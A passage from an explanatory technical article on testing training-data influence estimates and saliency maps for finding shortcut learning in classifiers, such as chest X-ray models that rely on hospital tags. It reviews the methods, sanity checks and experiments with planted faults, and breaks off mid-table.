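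A good LDS doesn't guarantee that the ten highest-ranked examples are the right ones, because LDS is computed from sums over half the training data. LDS also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that methods such as K-FAC can rank changes well and still get their size wrong by a large factor, so an influence score isn't a reliable estimate of how much the loss would change.

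Li and colleagues tested the two ends of the ranking more directly. For each of ten test passages, they removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tenth of the training data and retrained with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Removing LoRIF's highest-ranked passages raised perplexity by 7.9, while removing its lowest-ranked passages lowered it by 2.7. Both removals shortened training equally, so the difference must come from which passages were missing. Influence rankings therefore predict the direction of the change after retraining when large groups are removed.

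### Corpora with and without a property

Neither test shows whether the top-ranked examples are related to the behaviour that an engineer wants to explain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text and filtering out every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the model trained on the full text preferred "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences, so an influence method should rank those sentences highly.

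They did this for four grammatical patterns and for facts such as which city is the capital of Poland. For each test sentence, they scored every training sentence by its influence on the right version minus its influence on the wrong one, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the target property. They tried TrackStar, K-FAC and a plain comparison of gradients. Their baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

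| Property | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered text | Top ten with the property (best influence method) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
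| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

The 86% is based only on the "there" pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. These are a small part of the test, since the filtered model still got 91.3% of the "there" pairs right. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts.

BM25 scored perfectly because sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting one ranking from the other leaves a search for "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves a search for "France", which returns any sentence that mentions France. BM25 did much better on facts when the query was the correct sentence alone. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* had also found that BM25 beat TrackStar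 at finding passages that state a given fact, although the model didn't necessarily learn the fact from those passages.

For the same reason, a training sentence without the target property isn't necessarily a wrong result. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues judged most of the other results for grammar to be related in similar ways. The results for facts were less convincing. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team thinks the fragments rank highly because it scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight. The filtering experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not whether each of these other sentences did. The team trained only one model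 per condition, so some of the differences may be due to the seed.

### From a high score to a check

A high influence score for an error means that giving the training example slightly less weight would probably change that output, as long as the network stays close to its current state. The score doesn't show that the example is defective or that removing it would fix the error. The highest-scoring examples are therefore best used to form hypotheses about what they have in common. A keyword search, or an embedding similarity search for images, is worth running first because it takes seconds and may find the same examples.

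For models that take too much compute to retrain, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measures whether the output in question becomes more probable. On GPT-2 small, most methods with a higher LDS also did better on this test. But the test measures the effect of extra training on the examples rather than the effect of leaving them out.

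A stronger check is to change a whole group of examples and retrain. Suppose most of the top-ranked training examples for the patients that the tag-reading classifier misses are tagged pneumonia X-rays. The engineer could train on three versions of the data: the original, one with the tag painted out of the 2,000 highest-ranked tagged pneumonia X-rays, and one with it painted out of 2,000 others chosen at random. If both changes reduce the misses equally, the tag is a cause, but the ranking was useful only for drawing attention to it. If changing the highest-ranked X-rays helps more, the ranking was also useful for finding the images that matter most. She should train each version with several seeds. If the miss rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, five runs per version give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference between two versions, which is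 enough to detect a drop of 10 points but not one of 2.

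## What in the input did a prediction depend on?

An influence ranking lists whole X-rays, while a saliency map scores each pixel or region of a single X-ray by how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. If a classifier relies on the tag in the corner of an X-ray, its saliency map should be bright there. But researchers have defined "mattered" in several ways, so the same tag can be bright under one definition and dark under another.

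### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class's score S with respect to the input x. Pixel i gets

mapᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

This gradient holds the parameters fixed, unlike the one used in training, and measures how fast the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. For a linear score such as 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map is the two coefficients, 3 and 0.5. For a deep network, it describes only the effects of tiny changes to this image, and it often looks like scattered dots. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the remedy of adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).

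A gradient can also miss something that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays flat. Suppose x is the brightness of the tag and f is the pneumonia score. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the tag is dark on the gradient map, although removing the tag would lower the score from 1 to 0.

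Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope of f is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and the score for x is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path.

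The choice of baseline affects the scores. If the baseline is black, any pixel that is already black scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, and dark pixels tend to get small scores. Air looks dark on a normal X-ray, so a network that correctly ruled out pneumonia because the lungs were clear could appear to ignore the lungs.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to detect patterns. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, one per filter, and each grid shows where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids into a single map. Let Aᵏ be the grid of filter k, Z the number of cells in it, and y the class's score before the network converts it into a probability. Each filter gets a weight, which is the average gradient over its grid:

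αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one filter responds to lettering and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to clear lungs and has a weight of −0.2. A corner cell with activations of 4 and 0 gets a value of 2. A cell over the lungs with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0, so the map shows only the areas that raise the score for pneumonia. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so the map could locate a corner but not a letter.

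### LIME and SHAP

Two other popular methods use no gradients and only need to run the network on altered inputs. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides the image into patches, blanks out random selections of them, and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to predict the output based on which patches were visible. Each patch's coefficient in this model is its score.

SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose the pneumonia score is 0.1 with both the tag and the lungs blanked out, 0.7 with only the tag visible, 0.3 with only the lungs, and 0.8 with both. The tag raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.5 if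 it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The lungs raise it by 0.2 or 0.1, which averages to 0.15. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.8 and 0.1, so SHAP also satisfies completeness. With 20 patches there are over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or with a weighted regression, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes.

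Two methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. They acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

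Blanking out patches also creates images unlike any in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. LIME or SHAP could then count those irrelevant patches as evidence for a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. With this correction, both methods ranked the important parts of brain scans more accurately.

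### Testing for a concept

Each of these maps describes a single image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether predictions of a whole class depend on a concept chosen after training. To test for the tag, the engineer would collect X-rays with and without it, record their embeddings at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction v that points from the untagged side to the tagged side.

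For each pneumonia X-ray with embedding e, she calculates ∇h(e) · v, where h is the part of the network that turns the embedding into a pneumonia score. A positive value means that a small step in the "tagged" direction would raise the pneumonia score. The TCAV score is the share of X-rays with a positive value, so if 180 out of 200 are positive, it is 0.9. It measures how consistently the tagged direction raises the pneumonia score, not how much the diagnosis depends on the tag. Random directions can also get high TCAV scores, so she should compute scores for some of them for comparison.

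If all the tagged X-rays come from one hospital, v may represent everything that distinguishes that hospital's images. She can avoid this by pasting the tag onto half of a set of untagged X-rays, but only if she already suspects the tag. A saliency map might draw her attention to a tag she didn't suspect.

### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

The best argument for saliency maps is that they have revealed shortcuts nobody was looking for. Researchers call these Clever Hans cases, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to subtle changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it.

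Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model and divides it at each step among the units that contributed to it. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method, instead of a neural network. On some horse pictures, its LRP map was brightest over a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the team cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

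The second classifier was a neural network, and its map highlighted the horse and rider. Removing the tag barely affected the network, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of rectangular ones, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The team missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it by clustering the maps for each class, a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and looking at what each cluster had in common. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy resembles slice discovery, but it groups images by where their maps are bright and doesn't need any errors to start from.

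Zech and colleagues also used activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, to study their network that identified the hospital where an X-ray was taken. They traced its answers partly to the metal token in the corner of the image.

In the photograph cases, the map suggested a cause and an edited image confirmed it. An engineer using the same procedure on the tag-reading classifier would have to choose the right X-rays. The classifier mostly misses pneumonia in patients whose X-rays have no tag, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The engineer would be more likely to see the problem on X-rays with a tag, which the classifier usually diagnoses correctly.

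### Sanity checks

A map can look convincing without depending on the network at all. An edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes, involves no training, but its outline of a bird looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed two tests:

- Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the map each time.
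- Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both tests. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed.

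With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the map was still similar to the original if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Many displays show only the size of each score, so an engineer could easily mistake a randomised network's map for a working network's.

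Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the correct map may be the same for a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. These results are a few example images without similarity scores, but they are enough to show that Guided Backprop can depend on the network.

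*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises the test. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index, which depends on how their pixel values vary together. Two patterns of pure noise don't vary together, so a method that produced only noise would get one of the best possible scores on the test. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

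The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output before or after the randomisation, so a good map should give it a low score both times. In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how much the output fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

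Yona and Greenfeld's argument might explain why the Guided Backprop maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. Lower layers that kept their trained weights can't explain it, because none were left. The randomisation test is a reasonable way to reject a method whose maps never change on the engineer's own task, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

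Even if a map depends on the network, it may not answer the question that the engineer has in mind. Take three functions of one input x, each with a baseline of 0 and evaluated at x = 2:

- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at 2.
- g(x) = x/2, which is rising at 2.
- h(x) = 3x up to x = 1 and 5 − 2x after that, which is falling at 2.

The functions f, g and h all go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 2, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 1 for each function. But a small increase in x from 2 leaves f unchanged, raises g and lowers h. The score correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but not how the function behaves near the input.

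Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of answering yes when it does, and specificity the guaranteed chance of answering no when it doesn't. If the network could be any function with a few bends like those above, then

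specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the map and answered yes 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so no rule that uses the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all such functions, and real training might produce better-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. However, the image tests were about single pixels, which is a much finer question than whether a tag matters.

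Despite this result, a gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, and all the methods work if the model is linear. Knowing something about the function in advance also helps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies tabular data and proves that a gradient gives no information about a model's other predictions if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the model's slope and curvature are limited. For example, if the slope at x is 3 and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, then raising x by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.29 and 0.31. Similarly, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

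The most direct option is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether any small change to a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, with no false alarms and a sensitivity of over 90%. Checking only what happens when the watermark is removed takes two runs, one with the watermark and one with it painted out.

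A different impossibility arises when two features nearly always occur together, like the tag and the diseased lungs in the two-parameter classifier described earlier. Equally accurate networks can rely on such features to different degrees, so a ranking that stays the same across training runs has to be wrong for at least one network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). A map therefore describes one trained network, and the engineer should compute it again after retraining.

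### Attributions follow bright objects

If a map highlights a watermark, the network may have learned to use it, or the watermark may just stand out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the training data. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermark.

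The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Zech and colleagues reported as AUC) was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP and an older method called Deconvolution. In all three kinds of network, the watermark's area typically scored about twice the image's average when the watermark was present and about average when it was absent. Across the three kinds, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's score, depending on the method, while whether the training data had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3%.

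The maps were brightest over the watermark for networks trained on images without watermarks. This was partly right, because the watermark affected those networks, whose AUROC was 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. The networks trained on balanced data are a better example, because their AUROC was 0.89 with or without watermarks in the test images. Such a network may still use the watermark's pixels, harmlessly, to subtract the watermark from the image. An engineer who saw its maps would probably suspect a shortcut that the network doesn't have.

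Some of the methods' scores seem to depend on brightness itself. When the team reversed the encoding, so that darker pixels had higher numbers, the watermark lowered the area's score under the SHAP variant and one version of LRP, although the pictures were the same. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of network, unsurprisingly, since it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

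The study used one type of network and default settings, and did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME. Lapuschkin's neural network is also a partial counterexample, because LRP highlighted the horse and rider but not the equally visible tag. But a hospital's tag is usually bright metal lettering on a dark background, the kind of object these methods tend to highlight. Before drawing conclusions from a bright corner, the engineer could compute the same map for a network trained on X-rays with the tag painted out. If the corner is just as bright in that map, the original map is weak evidence of what her classifier has learned.

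### Can a map flag a wrong diagnosis?

Hospitals may want to use saliency maps to decide whether to trust individual diagnoses. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH. They tested both models on X-rays from other NIH patients and from two outside sites, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked for up to 12 findings per X-ray, making 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47 and 66% of the findings the models flagged as present were wrong, depending on the model and site.

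Radiologists outlined 520 findings from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% of the time for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose a point inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

To test whether maps reveal errors, the team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

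E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the score, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. If wrong diagnoses occur because the model relies on areas outside the chest, they should tend to have a lower E than correct ones.

AUROC here measures how well a number separates correct decisions from wrong ones. Suppose two correct flags have values of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong flags have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairs, the correct flag has the higher value in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless number gives 0.5. For the convolutional network's flags and Grad-CAM, the results were:

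| Site | E alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding E to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Confidence is the distance between the model's score and its threshold for flagging a finding. The detector in the last column also used how much the output changed when the X-ray was mirrored, and the team calibrated it at the NIH before testing it elsewhere. For both models, at every site, and for both missed and flagged findings, the data ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding E. An improvement of 0.011 would put about one more pair in 90 in the right order.

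Adding E made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed there. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right. The relationship also reversed with LIME and SHAP, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. Much of it probably came from differences in which findings the model flagged at each hospital. In an unplanned analysis, Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labels from each site. E then improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.052 but still did not help with wrong flags.

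Both models' Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so a map can depend on the network's weights without being useful for finding errors. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as plausible as the map for a correct flag. Confidence was a better guide to errors than the maps were. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the more concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

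The study summarised each map by a single number, which can't detect every shortcut. A network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube would also produce maps concentrated on the chest. The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether someone who looks through many maps would notice a repeated pattern. User studies and experiments with planted signals can test this.

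## How are the diagnostic methods themselves tested, and which faults does each find?

To test a diagnostic method, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. They usually plant the faults themselves, as Gwardys did in training code and Eyuboglu and colleagues did with slices. They can test saliency maps and influence estimates the same way.

### A faulty network and a sound one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether saliency maps can reveal that a classifier relies on the hospital's tag. She could take these steps:

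1. Train ten networks on X-rays in which the tag predicts pneumonia, and ten on the same X-rays with the tag on a random half of the patients.
2. Paste the tag onto untagged X-rays, to confirm that it changes the diagnoses of the first ten networks but not those of the other ten.
3. Make maps for all twenty networks from the same test images.
4. Count how often someone who looks at the maps reports the tag, separately for the faulty and the sound networks.

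The two sets of networks should differ only in the fault, because otherwise the maps could differ for some other reason. Each set should contain several networks, because a single pair could differ by chance.

The second step is necessary because a network does not always learn a signal that is in its data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks on recordings in which one kind of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. For four of the five pairs, the network did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. Recall (averaged over liquids and everything else) fell the most for liquids paired with female speech, from 0.85 to 0.58. But a network trained on dogs paired with clocks did equally well with and without the clock. Without this check, the researchers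 would have counted a correct report of no reliance on clocks as a miss.

The tests include sound networks to measure false alarms. Suppose the person looking at the maps reports a problem in 80% of the faulty networks and 50% of the sound ones. If one network in ten is faulty in practice, then in every 100 networks she would flag 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 45 of the 90 sound ones, so about 85% of her alarms would be false.

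### Four kinds of fault

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 saliency methods on faults from each category they had defined. To create a spurious signal, they placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds when they contained no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They compared each map with two reference maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The first reference assigned all the importance to the background. Against it, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The second reference was based on the network's own map of the background without the animal, and every method scored at least 0.78 against it. The maps therefore did reflect the background,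 though how well depends on the reference. These scores come only from the faulty network, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

To test whether the methods reveal wrong labels, the team flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared the map of a mislabelled image with the map of the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking at the maps would have little chance of spotting the wrong label.

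Resetting a network's top layers to random values hardly changed the maps from Guided Backprop and several related methods, as in the earlier sanity checks. The test of out-of-distribution inputs used pictures of clothing on networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The digit network's gradient maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing (SSIM 0.70), but their pixel rankings were unrelated (correlation 0.001). A program could therefore detect a difference that a person would probably overlook.

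The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one kind of saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both the sound network and the one that relied on backgrounds.

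Participants firmly rejected the networks with wrong training labels, reset layers or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely cited the maps. They were less certain about the network that relied on backgrounds. Maps are most needed for this fault, because such a network can get every breed right as long as the backgrounds stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may behave differently on tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves. An engineer without medical training, for example, can't judge predictions about chest X-rays.

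### Signals that nobody mentions

An engineer who already suspects the tag can test for it directly, so in 2022 Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They used the 85% and 10% thresholds described earlier to sort the networks into faulty and sound.

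They then used SSIM to compare maps in three ways:

- *Known signal*: the faulty network's map of a tagged image against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern*: the faulty network's map of an untagged image against the sound network's map of it. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would warn the user.
- *False alarm*: the two networks' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the sound network looks faulty too.

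A variant of the false alarm measure compares the sound network's map with the ideal one. For the tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

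Guided Backprop came closest to the ideal map for the faulty network, but also for the sound one. With gradient maps, the two networks' scores differed by only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps matched the ideal better than the faulty network's (0.76 against 0.71). Similarly, in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments, the maps were bright over watermarks whether or not the training data made the watermarks predictive. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

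The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps give no warning, but by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The maps of the faulty and sound networks therefore differed on untagged images, except with Guided Backprop. Whether that difference is a sign of the fault depends on how similar the maps of two sound networks trained from different seeds would be.

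Concept testing with TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

Influence estimates did respond to all three signals. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network was faulty than if it wasn't. But the user has to choose a test image with the signal and notice what those training images have in common. The estimates also came from a simplified linear copy of each network, so the result is only indirect evidence about influence estimates for the deep network itself.

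Finally, they asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Network and participants | No explanation | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network, uninformed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
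| Sound network, informed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty network, uninformed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty network, informed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the faulty network, and only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. Uninformed participants did rate the faulty network significantly lower with any of the explanations than with none. With influence estimates, however, they gave the sound and faulty networks the same median rating, so the estimates may have made them more cautious overall. One-point differences in rating deserve little weight, because informed participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty network above the sound one.

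### Information that people might miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures can't separate a good method from a useless one. In a simple test with two shapes, an ideal saliency method scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and a method that produced pure noise scored 0.965. The two methods' scores on the other two measures were nearly identical too. The measures also use different units for different types of explanation, so they can't show whether influence estimates work better than saliency maps.

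Their alternative is to train a second network, which I will call the judge, to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound network.

The score is the judge's accuracy on networks outside its training set, and 50% means the explanations carry no usable information. For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on computer-generated shapes, using 70 of each to train the judge and 30 to test it.

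| Explanation | Flat shapes | Coloured 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| TracIn | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three signals: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. On the 3D shapes, the judge was at least 98% accurate with Integrated Gradients maps, even for images that had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class. People saw nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

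This shows that explanations can contain information about a fault that people might not notice, but not that the information would help someone find an unknown signal. The judge learned from 70 networks with the same signal it had to detect, and an engineer who could build such a training set would already know what to look for. The judge may also have picked up other differences between networks trained on altered and unaltered data.

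Newer work looks for patterns across many explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* criticises most saliency studies of shortcuts for examining one image at a time. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and uses a permutation test to compare the rankings of different networks.

Bolaños and colleagues' program describes the patterns in words. It finds the moments in a recording that most affect the prediction and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class. The program keeps a description if at least three of the six models support it. The program clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, birds paired with wind, it produced only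 "continuous sound", which someone would have to investigate by listening.

The program named no planted shortcut in the five networks trained on clean data, but those recordings didn't contain the paired sounds. The dog network is a better control, because its data contained clocks and the program correctly didn't report them. The scoring also didn't count other mistaken descriptions. For applause, the program reported an "explosion" and a "beep" in the clean network, and an engineer would have had to investigate both.

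### How realistic are the faults?

Planted signals are often stronger and tidier than real ones. Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on every image of one age group, whereas real signals may affect only some patients or be spread across the image. One improvement is to vary the signal's strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch in different shares of the training images, then checks how much the network relies on it and whether the explanation highlights it.

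Collections of real faults have problems too. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five collections used to test debugging tools for training programs. Of 490 faults, 305 were suitable for analysis. They checked whether each benchmark entry met four conditions:

| Condition | Faults that met it |
|---|---|
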